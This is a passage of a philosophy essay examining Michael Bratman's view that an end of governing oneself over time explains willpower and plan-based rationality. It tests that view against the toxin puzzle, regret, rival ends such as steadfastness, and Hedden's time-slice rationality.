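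Bratman thinks the end affects Helen's standpoint first and her evaluation second. She evaluates the wine in light of what matters to her, which depends on her standpoint. Once her standpoint favours carrying out her plan, she can come to see stopping as the better choice. This kind of willpower may therefore begin while she still favours more wine, but when she stops, she is not acting against her evaluation at that time.

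Premise 1 is open to doubt, because it isn't obvious that Helen governs herself *at nine o'clock* when she keeps to one glass, unless she already has something like Bratman's end. Someone could say that she merely manages herself well, as Ulysses does, though the comparison is not very convincing because the ropes take the choice away from Ulysses and Helen still has to choose. The premise therefore rests mostly on the ordinary opinion that people govern themselves when they use willpower.

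A more practical objection to premise 3 is that most people who refuse a second glass would mention tomorrow's headache before self-governance. The headache is a good reason, but Helen has already taken it into account at nine o'clock and still finds more wine better. Bratman also allows that self-governance may be an implicit end, so she need not think about governing herself.

Helen might still prefer a general pattern of moderate evenings while wanting to make an exception tonight. In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, Bratman (2021) replies to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou that such general preferences are common and important, but denies that they must play a fundamental part in willpower. That seems right about Helen, because one heavy evening is compatible with a pattern of moderate ones. We therefore need a concern that applies tonight to explain why she should keep her resolution.

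The end may also seem to allow bootstrapping, because Helen's decision gives her something in favour of stopping that she would otherwise lack. Bratman denies that this is an unacceptable kind of bootstrapping. In his support, one could reply that her decision does not create a reason on its own. It matters because of an end she already has, just as a bet gives her a reason to stop because she already cares about money.

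No parallel argument supports an end of governing oneself at a single time. When Nina looks after her brother because she loves him, her love can guide her without her also being concerned about whether she is governing herself. Bratman thinks an agent needs a special end of self-governance only when she has to fit what she cares about now together with what she decided earlier. But governing oneself over time includes governing oneself at the times along the way, so someone who has the end of governing herself over time is also indirectly concerned with governing herself at those times.

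### A conditional and reflexive end

If Helen wanted as much self-governance over time as possible, she would have a reason never to take a nap. Bratman therefore makes the end *conditional*. It bears on her choice only if she is engaged in a planned activity that extends over time and her standpoint would support an option that also connects with her earlier plans in the right way. The end is *reflexive* because the standpoint in the second condition includes the end itself.

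This condition can be checked without circularity, although it sounds as though the end applied only if it applied. Consider a committee member who will vote for a motion only if her vote would carry it. If the other ten members are split five to five, her vote would carry the motion, so she votes for it. If four are for it and six against, her vote would make no difference, so she abstains. Her condition mentions her own vote, but she can check it by supposing that she votes for the motion and counting the votes.

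Helen's case works in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at nine o'clock she assigns a value of 10 to drinking more and 7 to abstaining, leaving aside her end of governing herself over time. If that end counted, with weight *w*, abstaining would be worth 7 + *w*, which is more than 10 only if *w* is above 3.

Suppose *w* is 5. If we count the end, abstaining comes to 12 and drinking stays at 10, so her standpoint would support abstaining. She could then abstain while both governing herself at nine o'clock and carrying out her morning plan. This meets the condition, so the end applies and her standpoint shifts to support abstaining.

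If *w* is 2, abstaining would come to only 9 even with the end's support. Helen would then be acting against her standpoint by abstaining, so she would not govern herself at nine o'clock, and therefore would not govern herself over the whole day. Because abstaining would not achieve the end, the condition fails. The end gives abstaining no support, and the value of abstaining stays at 7. If she drinks, she may still govern herself at nine o'clock, but not over the whole day.

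The condition is therefore less strange than it first looks. Ruth had no reason to govern her evenings when no drug would clear her head. Similarly, Helen's concern for her self-governance gives her no reason to make a choice that could not amount to self-governance.

Bratman claims only that the end of self-governance sometimes prevails over temptation. The objection to Holton in *Reconsidering Resolutions* suggests a further difficulty. If temptation can weaken a second-order intention, it can presumably weaken Helen's concern for her self-governance too. Its weight might be 5 at breakfast and 2 by the time someone offers her more wine. Bratman can accept this, because he wants to explain how willpower *can* be self-governance, and an agent whose end loses its weight under temptation does not use willpower. But it means that having the end in the morning does not guarantee that Helen will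 resist temptation that night.

Numbers like these do not fit every choice. Sartre's pupil cannot compare staying with his mother and leaving to fight. If he valued each at exactly 7, any small advantage, such as a more comfortable passage to England, would settle the matter. But as Bratman notes, drawing on Raz, one can often add a consideration in favour of one of two incomparable options and still be unable to compare them. So after the young man has decided to stay, his concern for governing his life over time may not make staying the better option.

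The end of self-governance can still support staying. Even without that end, his loyalty to his mother gives staying some support in his standpoint, so he could stay without acting against himself. Staying would also follow through on his decision, so the condition holds. The end therefore counts against shuffling, although it may not rank his two options.

### The toxin puzzle

So far the end of self-governance has favoured keeping plans that seem worth keeping. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether it also favours keeping pointless ones. Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* recounts a version in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. He has a reliable device for detecting intentions, and he will pay when the bank opens, before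 you have to drink. You may not make a side bet or use a machine that would force you to drink.

To earn the money, you need only form the intention. But you know that at noon you will already have the money or have missed it, so you will have no reason to make yourself ill. Kavka thought this makes it impossible to form the intention.

Bratman supposes that you somehow decide to drink the toxin and receive the money. Drinking at noon would carry out your earlier plan, and you have the end of governing yourself over time, so your standpoint at noon may favour drinking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you value staying well at 10 and drinking a mild toxin at 7. If your end of self-governance has a weight of 5, it would raise the value of drinking to 12, just as it raised the value of abstaining for Helen. Drinking would then count as governing yourself, even though it would make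 you ill and gain you nothing.

Bratman thinks this is plainly the wrong result. He could say that the end never outweighs the wish to stay well, but he has already allowed it to outweigh Helen's wish for more wine and sees no principled reason why the two wishes should always differ in weight.

He looks instead at how the agent will see her choice later. Tomorrow Helen will not regret stopping at one glass, but she would regret drinking more. Similarly, you would regret drinking the toxin but not pouring it away. Regret counts here only if it is based on what you believed about the facts when you acted. If you regretted drinking the toxin because it turned out to be worse than the billionaire had said, that regret would not count.

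Plans often extend beyond the main action to what Bratman calls *plan's end*, when the agent looks back on what she has done. Governing yourself over time means acting "together" with yourself throughout this period. Helen's abstaining fits both her morning resolution and her attitude tomorrow. Drinking the toxin fits your midnight decision but conflicts with your attitude once you are ill, so it lacks the connections that self-governance over time requires. The condition on self-governance as an end is therefore not met, and that end does not support drinking, however heavily you weigh it.

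### Whether the regret condition is principled

This condition gives the right answer in both cases. Bratman was already using expected regret before he introduced the new end, so he did not invent the condition to rescue it. In 2005 he argued that a planning agent normally identifies with how she will see things later, and that knowing she will regret a second glass can undermine her present preference for it. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) again argues that anticipated regret can help make it rational to keep a resolution. If planning involves thinking of a later life as one's own, it makes sense for one's later view to matter.

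But Bratman assumes that you will regret drinking the toxin. When the plan is over, you will presumably still have the end of governing yourself over time. If drinking counted as self-governance, you could look back and value it at 12 against 10, as you did at noon, and would have no reason to regret it. If it didn't count, you would regret it. So whether you regret drinking seems to depend on whether it was self-governance, which is the question Bratman wants to use the regret to settle.

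He could avoid the circle by setting this end aside when he asks what you would regret. Your other concerns would favour having poured the toxin away, and tomorrow Helen's other concerns will favour having stopped at one glass. On this reading, a concern for self-governance over time supports carrying out a plan only if your other concerns will not later give you cause to regret it. Sartre's pupil can meet this condition too. After the war he may be sad about what he missed by staying, but if he still cannot compare his two options, he need not think that he chose wrongly.

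It is also unclear *when* the agent should look back. Keinan and Kivetz report in *Repenting Hyperopia* that as time passes, people increasingly regret having resisted temptation, for example by choosing work over pleasure. Helen may be glad tomorrow that she stopped at one glass, but wish in twenty years that she had been less careful at parties. Bratman can answer that the plan sets the period, and a plan for one party doesn't extend over twenty years. But someone could also say that the toxin plan ends with the last swallow, before you feel ill, so the regret would come too late to count.

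Hinchman supports the point with another example. You are about to join a cult that will, as a side effect, make you hate your parents. You love them now, so you intend to spend a week with them first to show them that you do. You expect to regret that week soon afterward and never stop regretting it. If expected regret ruled out intentions, you could not form this one, just as you could not form the intention to drink the toxin. But you obviously can form it, and the hatred you expect to feel seems irrelevant.

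Hinchman thinks it would exclude too much to discount all regret that comes from a change in one's values. Someone who now despises the suburbs may expect to feel differently when she has children, and she can sensibly take that into account. Bratman might instead say that the plan to visit your parents ends with the week, before the cult changes you. But he would need a further reason to end that plan early while extending the toxin plan until you are ill.

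Hinchman keeps the idea of looking back but drops the appeal to what you expect you will actually feel. He thinks that when you form an intention, you project a later point of view that continues the thinking behind it. From that point of view, you must not regret having *trusted* the intention, as you would if you asked yourself what you had been thinking. The week with your parents passes this test because it makes sense in light of the love that led you to plan it. Drinking the toxin fails because you planned it for the money, which you would already have by noon. Helen's resolution passes because the concerns that led her to make it will still make sense of it tomorrow.

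This version separates the cases better, but it makes regret less important. You would regret trusting the midnight intention because by noon drinking has no point, and one may wonder why the theory shouldn't just appeal to that. Hinchman thinks instead that drinking would be irrational *because* you would regret having trusted the intention. Bratman faces a further complication, since once an agent cares about governing herself over time, carrying out any decision can seem to have a point, namely that she decided on it. He therefore needs some limit on which decisions the end of self-governance can support, and a limit based on the concerns that led to the decision seems less arbitrary than one based on whatever she happens to feel later.

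Even with such a limit, the end helps only an agent that already has it. Another guest might break the same resolution, regret it the next morning, and still not care whether he had governed himself over the day.

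## Whether rationality favours having this end

This guest, Oscar, planned in the morning to stop at one glass, but at nine o'clock he preferred to have more, and he did. Bratman thinks there is still something irrational about Oscar, because he makes plans and could govern himself over time but doesn't care whether he does.

Bratman's norm for sticking to plans, Diachronic Plan Rationality, isn't enough to show this. Grčki (2020) quotes it in full in *Planning, Reasons and Rationality over Time*. It applies to a planning agent who is in the middle of a planned activity and has governed herself so far. If carrying on would fit her present standpoint, and so would let her keep governing herself both now and over time, it is normally at least somewhat irrational for her to choose something that prevents this. Bratman calls the result a "modest plan conservatism".

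The norm is modest because it applies only when carrying on fits the agent's present standpoint. If Helen cares enough about governing herself over time, her standpoint at nine o'clock supports stopping at one glass, and the norm counts against drinking more. Oscar has no such concern, so his standpoint favours more wine and the norm doesn't apply to him. Anyone could escape the norm in cases of temptation by not caring about self-governance, so Bratman adds a norm about the caring itself.

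### The norm and its scope

He calls it the Rational End of Diachronic Self-Governance, or REDSG:

A planning agent that can govern itself over time would be "pro tanto irrational" if it lacked "an end of diachronic self-governance".

*Pro tanto* means "as far as it goes". Someone who lacks the end has a rational fault, but other considerations can outweigh it. Most of Bratman's norms are also *defeasible*, which means that in some cases a person can depart from them without any fault. This can happen when the choice is trivial, or when it is tragic, like that of the mother in William Styron's *Sophie's Choice*, who has to decide which of her children will live. It can also happen when someone with a very full diary sensibly intends every item in it while believing that she won't manage them all. According to a note in *Rational Planning Agency*, none of these exceptions bears on REDSG, so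 Bratman states it without them. Grčki describes the norm as quite weak, and its scope is narrow, but within that scope it has fewer exceptions than the others.

In another note, Bratman limits his claim to agents who already have certain capacities. He argues that they should have this end, but not that anyone should acquire the capacities. The creature that has beliefs and desires but can't make plans is therefore not irrational for lacking the end, and neither is a planner who forgets every plan within an hour.

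The norm applies to an agent "able to govern itself over time". Bratman must mean that Oscar, who doesn't care about governing himself, has this ability because he could come to care without gaining any new mental power, just as a man who has never taken an interest in his garden is able to look after it. On Bratman's account, Helen can govern herself by keeping her resolution only because she cares about governing herself. If an agent had to care already to count as able, Oscar would lack the ability, and the norm would apply only to agents who already have the end.

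REDSG also differs in form from the norm for sticking to plans. Ferrero gathers from Bratman's earlier essays that a genuinely diachronic constraint should, among other things, favour a pattern of attitudes across time. The norm for sticking to plans does this, because it concerns how a choice fits with earlier plans. But an agent could satisfy REDSG by caring about the right thing at a single moment, even though what the agent cares about extends over time.

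### The argument for the norm

One can reconstruct Bratman's argument from the series of norms that Grčki quotes, each of which builds on the one before:

1. If an agent is able to govern itself, rationality favours its having a coherent standpoint and choosing in line with it.
2. A planning agent's standpoint includes its plans, so rationality favours keeping those plans consistent and means-end coherent.
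3. If a planning agent is also able to govern itself over time, rationality favours carrying on with a planned activity when this fits its present standpoint.
4. The best explanation of these norms is that rationality favours the attitudes and choices an agent needs in order to govern itself, if it is able to do so.
5. To govern itself over time, a planning agent normally needs to care about doing so.
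6. So rationality favours caring about it, for planning agents that are able to govern themselves over time.

Grčki reports that Bratman defends REDSG in the spirit of an inference to the best *normative* explanation. A person making such an inference looks for the principle that best justifies judgements she already accepts, much as a doctor looks for the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms. Someone who thinks she should return a borrowed book, repay a loan and hand in a lost wallet may conclude that in general she should give people what is theirs.

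Step 4 mentions only attitudes and choices because an agent needs many other things to govern itself, such as being awake, and falling asleep isn't irrational. Even so, step 6 goes further than the norms it builds on. Those norms concern how an agent's attitudes and choices fit together, while REDSG specifies one thing for the agent to care about.

The word "normally" in step 5 matters too. Martin gets to the pitch by seven every Tuesday, and nothing ever tempts him to stay at home. His standpoint supports playing all along, so he can govern himself without being concerned about self-governance. Bratman allows for simple cases like this. He thinks the end "stands guard" over an agent's plans, which planning agents need because temptation, especially to put things off, is so common. So Martin needs the end only to make his self-governance more robust.

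Caring about one's self-governance is a lasting state, which people can't take up for one evening and drop for the next. If planning agents generally need this lasting concern, that is a ground for having it. Once they have it, it can bear on each occasion. This avoids Setiya's complaint about rule worship, provided that the concern gives people real reasons.

In his review of Bratman's 2018 book, Millgram doubts the inference and asks whether it is practical or theoretical. If it is practical, an agent adopts the end because it fits well with the attitudes she already has. But an agent who can reason this way once can presumably do it all the time, and she would then adopt many of her ends and plans because they fit well with the others. Millgram thinks this would be a surprisingly large change to Bratman's picture of practical rationality.

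If the inference is theoretical, it shows planning agents an end they already have, perhaps without knowing it. Millgram finds this hard to believe. Romance novels and thrillers suggest that many people long to be swept away by passions or events. People also have children, or take jobs under capricious employers, though both make it harder to plan their lives. They use mobile phones to rearrange their day almost minute by minute. Millgram thinks this behaviour shows that people care much less about self-governance than about convenience.

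Millgram's evidence counts against the claim that most of us have this end, but not directly against the claim that we *should* have it, since people can fall short of a norm. But it makes step 5 less secure. If people care only a little about governing themselves, this concern will seldom overcome a real temptation, so it can't explain much of the willpower they show.

Bratman's phrase about normative explanation suggests a reply to the other half of the dilemma. The inference leads to a *norm*, and Helen need not have reasoned her way to the end. Step 4 also explains why rationality doesn't favour every end that would fit well with an agent's attitudes. Taking up botany might suit Colin's habits of observation, but he doesn't need it to govern himself.

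### Reasons that come from ends

*Rational Planning Agency* adapts a model of reasons from Bernard Williams and Mark Schroeder, on which an agent's reasons depend on its ends. In Schroeder's example, there will be dancing at a party. This is a reason for Ronnie to go, because he loves dancing, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. Roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would serve one of their ends. Combined with the end of self-governance, the model has the following results:

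1. Helen has the end of governing herself over time.
2. She has a reason to do what serves her ends.
3. So she has a reason to govern herself over time.
4. Governing herself over time requires keeping her plans consistent and means-end coherent, so she has a reason to do that.
5. It also normally requires caring about governing herself over time, so she has a reason to go on caring.

Step 3 fills a gap in Bratman's 2009 argument, which assumed that we have a reason to govern ourselves. Step 4 uses the transmission principle for reasons, which also caused trouble in the smoker case, to derive a reason to be coherent from that reason. If Brunero's son cared about governing himself, he had a reason to be coherent even on the rainy Saturday.

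On this model, Bratman also doesn't have to show that self-governance is always valuable. The swindler has a reason to govern himself if he cares about doing so, just as he has a reason to buy a better printer for his forged cheques, but few people would think that having either reason reflects well on him.

But Ronnie's reason to go to the party disappears if he stops loving dancing. If our reason to be coherent depended on something equally optional, it would be a poor answer to Kolodny. Bratman wants a reason that is "systematically present" where the plan norms apply. Shemmer describes it as fundamental, meaning it doesn't derive merely from the advantages of being the kind of agent who generally follows the norms. REDSG helps because an agent to whom it applies either has the end, and therefore the reason, or is rationally at fault.

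Oscar has the fault. On the simple version of the model, he has no reason of self-governance to be coherent or to acquire the end. If the model were revised so that agents' reasons also depended on ends they *should* have, Oscar would have a reason to govern himself. But that reason would come from REDSG, so it couldn't also support REDSG.

Millgram also objects that Bratman's argument begs the question against opponents such as Raz, because it starts from an end, and Raz thinks that reasons come from what is valuable and not from people's ends. Bratman can't avoid this objection by saying that coherence is a part of self-governance rather than a means to it, because Millgram counts a part of one's end as a means to it. If Bratman appealed to the value of self-governance instead, he would need to give Raz an argument that it is valuable.

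Millgram thinks Bratman should treat coherence as a precondition. Unless a planning agent's intentions are coherent, there is no answer to where it stands, and so nothing to assess as rational or irrational. Bratman is wary of arguing from the preconditions of agency because he thinks there can be agents that don't plan. Millgram replies that something can be a precondition for planning agents alone. Millgram's suggestion might rescue the norm of means-end coherence, though Brunero's professor, who is incoherent but plainly in favour of the revisions, is as much of a problem for it as for the original argument. It doesn't help with REDSG, since it was clear at nine o'clock where Oscar stood.

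### The keystone

Bratman can accept that this won't persuade Raz, because he has another audience in mind. *Rational Planning Agency* asks whether the plan norms would be stable under a planning agent's own reflection. He compares this with Christine Korsgaard's remark that if the problem with morality is that it might not survive reflection, the solution is that it might. One essay in Bratman's 2018 book presents this reflection as a conversation with a planning agent called Kate. She asks whether she has any reason to be a planning agent, and whether she could be one only when it suits her. Bratman answers that planning is part of how she governs her own life, and that she can't stop at will because planning is embedded in her psychology.

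Kate is looking for a *reflective equilibrium*, in which her principles and particular judgements support one another after she has adjusted each in the light of the rest. She might begin with the judgement that it was silly to plan two trips for the same weekend, and with the principle that plans should be consistent. When she asks what is bad about inconsistency, she finds that it keeps her from governing herself, and that this matters to her because she cares about governing her own life. She can also ask whether to go on caring. Caring is normally part of what it takes to govern her life over time, and she has a reason to govern it over time because she cares about doing so.

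This is why Bratman calls the end a "rationally self-sustaining" keystone, after the stone at the top of an arch that locks the other stones in place while they hold it up. Kate could agree that the plan norms track the conditions of self-governance but, if she lacked the end, see no reason to care. Having the end gives her a reason to follow the norms and a reason to keep the end.

Bratman compares the end of self-governance with the concern behind what P. F. Strawson called the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. Strawson pointed out that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. We have these attitudes because we care whether other people act towards us with goodwill, malice or indifference. Given this concern, we can ask whether it makes sense to resent a particular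 person, but Strawson thought that the framework of attitudes as a whole neither needs nor allows a justification from outside. Similarly, Kate can explain what is wrong with an inconsistent plan by appealing to her concern for self-governance, but that concern is part of the framework she is examining.

The comparison is weakest on Strawson's strongest claim, that it is practically inconceivable for people to give up the reactive attitudes altogether, since these are so much a part of living with others. Bratman regards the end of self-governance as entrenched but contingent, and not essential to agency. Kate may be unable to stop planning, but that doesn't show she must keep the end, since Oscar also plans and manages without it.

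### Other ends that sustain themselves

The support in this equilibrium is circular. The plan norms matter to Kate because they track the conditions of self-governance, self-governance matters to her because of her end, and the case for the end relies on the norms. Such a circle can show that a set of attitudes is stable. One way to test whether it also shows that rationality favours them is to look for less attractive ends that sustain themselves just as well.

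Suppose that Brother Anselm cares about obeying his abbot for its own sake, and that the abbot has told the monks to care about obedience. On the ends-based model, Anselm has a reason to do what the abbot says, and therefore a reason to keep caring about obedience. His end supports its own continuation, but that does not show that rationality favours obeying abbots.

Bratman could reply that Anselm's end depends on the abbot. If the abbot told the monks to stop caring about obedience, Anselm's end would give him a reason to abandon it. Self-governance as an end doesn't depend on anyone's orders in this way, because caring about self-governance is normally part of governing oneself over time.

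Sobel's "premium on steadfastness" is harder to set aside. Suppose a woman cares about sticking to her plans for its own sake. When temptation changes her evaluation, this concern may be all that keeps her to her plan, so she can't be reliably steadfast without it. She therefore has a reason to keep the concern, even if no one orders her to. The concern also supports the other plan norms, since she can't carry out plans that conflict, or plans whose necessary means she won't take. Her end seems to be a keystone too, but Bratman rejects such an end as mere tidiness.

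Bratman can say that steadfastness would hold up less well on reflection, because it would give the agent a reason to drink Kavka's toxin, and this would conflict with her other concerns. Bratman's end is conditional, but someone could add the same condition to steadfastness. He could then insist that governing one's own life is "worth wanting" and tidiness is not. That seems right, but it makes the difference depend on the value of self-governance, and he had hoped not to rely on that value.

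A better answer draws on the argument for REDSG. An end of steadfastness fits the norms about plans, but it doesn't explain the norm that an agent should choose in line with her own standpoint, since people can stick to a plan even when it conflicts with everything else they care about. Self-governance explains both that norm and the others. Bratman's end therefore differs from steadfastness in that it better explains the norms of rationality, and being self-sustaining adds only stability.

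### Two roads to San Francisco

This answer depends on the norms that the end is supposed to explain, and the norm for sticking to plans is the most disputed. In *On self-governance over time*, Tenenbaum grants that self-governance can support norms that apply at a single time, such as means-end coherence, but argues that it isn't clear the reasoning extends to norms that apply over time. He also doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can play the role Bratman gives it.

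The two cases might differ because Anna has no clear position on what to do if she plans to be in two places at ten on Thursday. If she instead drops one plan and takes up another, her position changes but is clear at every moment.

An example from Bratman shows how much depends on this. A driver can reach San Francisco equally well by Highway 280 or Highway 101. She decides on 280 well before the junction, but reconsiders as she approaches it. Nobody is relying on her choice, and she hasn't done anything that would make 280 easier. Does her earlier decision give her any reason to take 280?

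It would be strange for her to think so. Suppose she had guessed that morning, on evenly balanced evidence, that the home side would win the evening's match. If a friend asked her at lunch to reconsider, she wouldn't count the guess as evidence. Bratman could object that prediction is a special case, because beliefs should match the facts and settling them early has no value in itself. But it seems just as odd to count her decision about the road as a reason once she is really reconsidering it.

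Bratman's theory nevertheless seems to give her a reason to take 280. She cares about governing herself over time, and on his theory she would do so slightly less if she took 101, because she would carry forward only her larger plan of driving to San Francisco and not her plan to take 280.

He could say that the reason exists but is too small to notice. As Schroeder has pointed out, intuition is bad at distinguishing a very small reason from no reason at all. This reply would be good in most cases, but here the two roads are otherwise exactly equal, so even the smallest reason would make 280 the better choice, and the driver would be making a mistake if she took 101. It is much harder to believe that she would be making a mistake than that she has a tiny reason. This problem doesn't arise for Sartre's pupil, because he can't compare his two options.

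Bratman's norm for sticking to plans has an exception for trivial cases, so it needn't imply that the driver is irrational if she switches. He could limit the end in the same way, by saying that she is concerned with governing her life and that nothing in her life depends on which road she takes. She would then have no reason to prefer 280, which seems right. But if a case is trivial because little depends on the choice, then in cases that aren't trivial something else will often favour keeping the plan. Ferrero can say that this other consideration is the agent's only reason to keep it.

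Bratman has replied to Tenenbaum that the significance he gives to this end need not lead to unacceptable bootstrapping. The end's conditional form lends the reply some support, because it keeps the end from favouring a plan that the agent's standpoint as a whole would oppose. The driver's standpoint supports 280 as much as any other road, so her decision doesn't turn a bad option into a good one. That makes the bootstrapping less alarming, but it still seems wrong that her decision should add anything at all.

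Switching can still be a serious failure. If the driver changes her mind at every mile, she may pass both turnings. But we can explain her failure without appealing to an end of self-governance. *Rational Powers in Action II*, a blog post on instrumental rationality, recommends a theory on which rationality is "genuinely extended". The theory assesses an agent over a period of time, not one moment at a time, and adds no special norms to connect the moments. A later post, *Rational Powers in Action III*, gives the example of someone listening to the radio while baking a cake. He could always listen for one more millisecond, and no single millisecond would spoil the cake. If he keeps listening, he may act rationally at every moment and still fail to act rationally over the whole period. On this theory, intentions about the future are dispensable, and the driver's mistake is that she wanted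 to get to San Francisco and never took a road that leads there.

This explanation works only where an agent fails to achieve something she wanted throughout. It is less useful for Helen, whose evaluation of the wine changes at nine o'clock, and Bratman can still claim to explain how she governs herself by keeping her resolution. But the driver can see why she shouldn't dither just from her wish to reach the city. She can keep her plans consistent, take the necessary means and arrive on time without caring whether she has governed herself.

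## The objection that rationality alone does not require it

A critic of Bratman can object that rationality doesn't require an agent to care about her own autonomy. If a driver can reach San Francisco without caring whether she has governed herself, perhaps someone could live her whole life that way and never be irrational. If a woman intends to catch a train and believes she must set off now, structural rationality requires her to intend to set off or to change one of those attitudes. It doesn't require her to want to go anywhere. Her ends come from elsewhere, such as her upbringing or her view of what is worthwhile. So an agent could be fully coherent without having autonomy among her ends.

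The form of the requirements supports the critic. Brunero's son could become coherent by intending to do his chores or by giving up the bike ride. REDSG, Bratman's norm that a planning agent should have the end of governing itself over time, offers no such choice, because being a planning agent is not an attitude that someone can drop to restore coherence. Even if the norm covers the whole conditional, so that rationality requires that [if you are a planning agent who can govern yourself over time, you have the end of doing so], in practice an agent can comply only by acquiring the end.

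Bratman might appeal to a broader idea of structural rationality. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, quotes Ferrero's definition, on which claims of structural rationality concern how attitudes relate to each other under norms that come from the attitudes' functions and from "their attributability to a single and unified subject". If nobody could be a single subject without a certain end, structural rationality in this sense might favour having that end. But Oscar was plainly a single subject all evening, even though he drank more than he had planned. Bratman needs the end for self-governance, which requires more than unity, and the critic wants to know why rationality should favour self-governance.

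### What Bratman concedes

According to the *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the end of governing ourselves over time is "entrenched, though contingent". People can't easily give it up, but someone could act, and even make plans, without having it.

Bratman thereby gives up on showing that Oscar must care about governing himself because he makes plans. He also gives up one way of finding a reason for every planning agent to be coherent. Kate could discover that an agent without the end of self-governance may agree that the plan norms track the conditions of self-governance and still see no reason to care.

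The concession does not refute REDSG. People are not consistent by nature either, and inconsistency can still be a fault. So Bratman can hold both that the end is contingent and that anyone able to govern herself over time is at fault for lacking it. But he can't defend the second claim to someone who lacks the end by appealing to a concern she doesn't have.

In his review of Bratman's 2018 book, Millgram notes that Bratman at one point limits his discussion to people who care about self-governance. This limit is sensible if Bratman wants to show that someone like Kate can be content with her norms, but it excludes the agent the critic has in mind, who doesn't care about self-governance.

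### A week without the end

Greta plans when planning is useful and drops her plans when her evaluation changes. She cares about her brother, her dog and watching snooker, but not about whether she directs her own life.

On Monday she buys a £30 train ticket to visit her brother on Saturday, because the price will rise to £70 by Friday. A colleague then invites her to lunch on Saturday, and she declines only because she can't be in both places. Her intentions are consistent, and she could combine them into a single plan for the weekend, so she also satisfies the norm of agglomerativity.

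On Tuesday she remembers the dog. She believes she can go only if her neighbour takes it, and that she must ask him tonight. She intends to ask him, and does. She is means-end coherent because she wants to see her brother. She also seems to govern herself on both days, since Bratman thinks an agent can govern herself at a single time without caring about self-governance.

Greta also has to choose by Friday between a nursing course and a year's work on her cousin's farm. Both attract her, and she can't compare them. On Monday night she chooses nursing and looks up rooms near the college. On Wednesday, having learned nothing new, she reconsiders and chooses the farm. This is shuffling, to which Bratman's norm for sticking to plans applies. Her standpoint still gives nursing some support, so she could have kept her plan without acting against herself, and a year of her life is not a trivial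 matter. By Bratman's standards she is at least somewhat irrational, whether or not we accept REDSG.

But this is the most disputed of his norms. Suppose Greta accepts the farm on Friday and has a good year there. Nobody was counting on her to become a nurse, and she lost only the ten minutes she spent looking at rooms. Ferrero would presumably see nothing wrong with her change of mind. If she had changed her mind daily until both offers lapsed, she would have missed two things she wanted, and she could recognize that mistake without caring about self-governance.

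She has set aside Thursday evening for her tax return, which is due at midnight. At seven the snooker starts, and her evaluation shifts. She knows she will pay a £100 penalty and will regret watching when tomorrow comes, but tonight she thinks the match is worth it, so she watches. As with Oscar, the norm for sticking to plans doesn't apply, and REDSG is the only one of Bratman's norms that counts against her.

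On Friday she regrets it, as expected, and arranges for an accountant to do next year's return. Like Ulysses, she manages her later conduct by changing her situation. She doesn't mind that this falls short of self-governance, as long as the return gets done.

Greta's brother has organised everything for Saturday. He tells her to be at the museum by two, and she works out which bus to take. She has never considered whether to live by someone else's directions, unlike the monk who took a vow of obedience, who has thought about living this way and taken a stand in favour of it.

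Millgram's review has a similar example, of a battalion commander acting on orders. His superiors expect him to plan consistently, and if he doesn't, he surely goes wrong in the same way as someone who runs her own life and plans inconsistently. Millgram concludes that both failures should have the same explanation, whereas Bratman's explanation seems to cover only people who care about self-governance. Bratman can reply that self-governance is not independence, so an officer who willingly obeys orders may still govern himself. But this reply doesn't help with Greta, who would be as incoherent as anyone else if she intended to be at the museum by two but didn't intend to take the only bus. Bratman can say that she would fall short of governing herself on Saturday whether she minded or not. That may explain what is wrong with her attitudes, but if her reasons depend on her ends, it doesn't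 yet give her a reason to change them.

### Rationality at a single time

When Greta changed her mind on Wednesday, she broke a norm that applies over time but none that applies at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it this way. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that there are no such requirements.

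The obvious objection comes from cases like Hedden's Fickle Frank, a physicist who gets no new evidence all day but believes four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in turn. Frank seems irrational, yet four physicists at a conference might each hold a different one of these views and all be rational. This suggests that people have to coordinate their attitudes with their own earlier ones but not, in the same way, with other people's. Hedden thinks the contrast comes entirely from the evidence. The physicists may believe different things because they have different evidence, while what Frank ought to believe stays the same all day because his evidence does.

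Hedden's view consists of two theses. *Synchronicity* is the claim that the attitudes you ought to have at one time do not directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. *Impartiality* is the claim that, in determining what attitudes you ought to have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

He supports them with puzzles about personal identity. A woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York, which scans and vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either of them is Pre. Now suppose that Lefty learns some proposition E. According to *Conditionalization*, the most widely accepted rule for updating beliefs, her new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal her old confidence in H given E:

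P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

But if Lefty is not Pre, she has no earlier confidence to which the rule could apply. Hedden finds it implausible that we must settle who Lefty is before we can say what she ought to believe, since he thinks only her present evidence matters. He adds that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's perspective on the world, which consists of one's present mental state.

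The paper is only about belief, but according to a review of his book *Reasons Without Persons*, he rejects the idea that rationality involves any kind of unity over time. If he is right, Greta was not irrational on Wednesday. REDSG would also be hard to keep. Synchronicity alone doesn't exclude it, because an agent could have the required end at a single moment. But REDSG would require Greta to give her own earlier plans an importance that other people's plans lack, which seems to conflict with Impartiality. She could still choose to care more about her own plans, as she cares more about her own dog than about other people's dogs, but rationality would not require it.

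Hedden's arguments are less convincing about plans than about beliefs. He considers rewriting Conditionalization in terms of psychological continuity instead of personal identity, but objects that continuity comes in degrees, which would be hard to build into the rule, and that continuity has no bearing on what is true. Bratman can answer both objections in the case of plans. He already accepts that self-governance over time comes in degrees, and he can explain why continuity matters to it. If Pre planned to become a nurse and Lefty wakes up with that intention, Lefty can carry the plan forward whether or not she is Pre.

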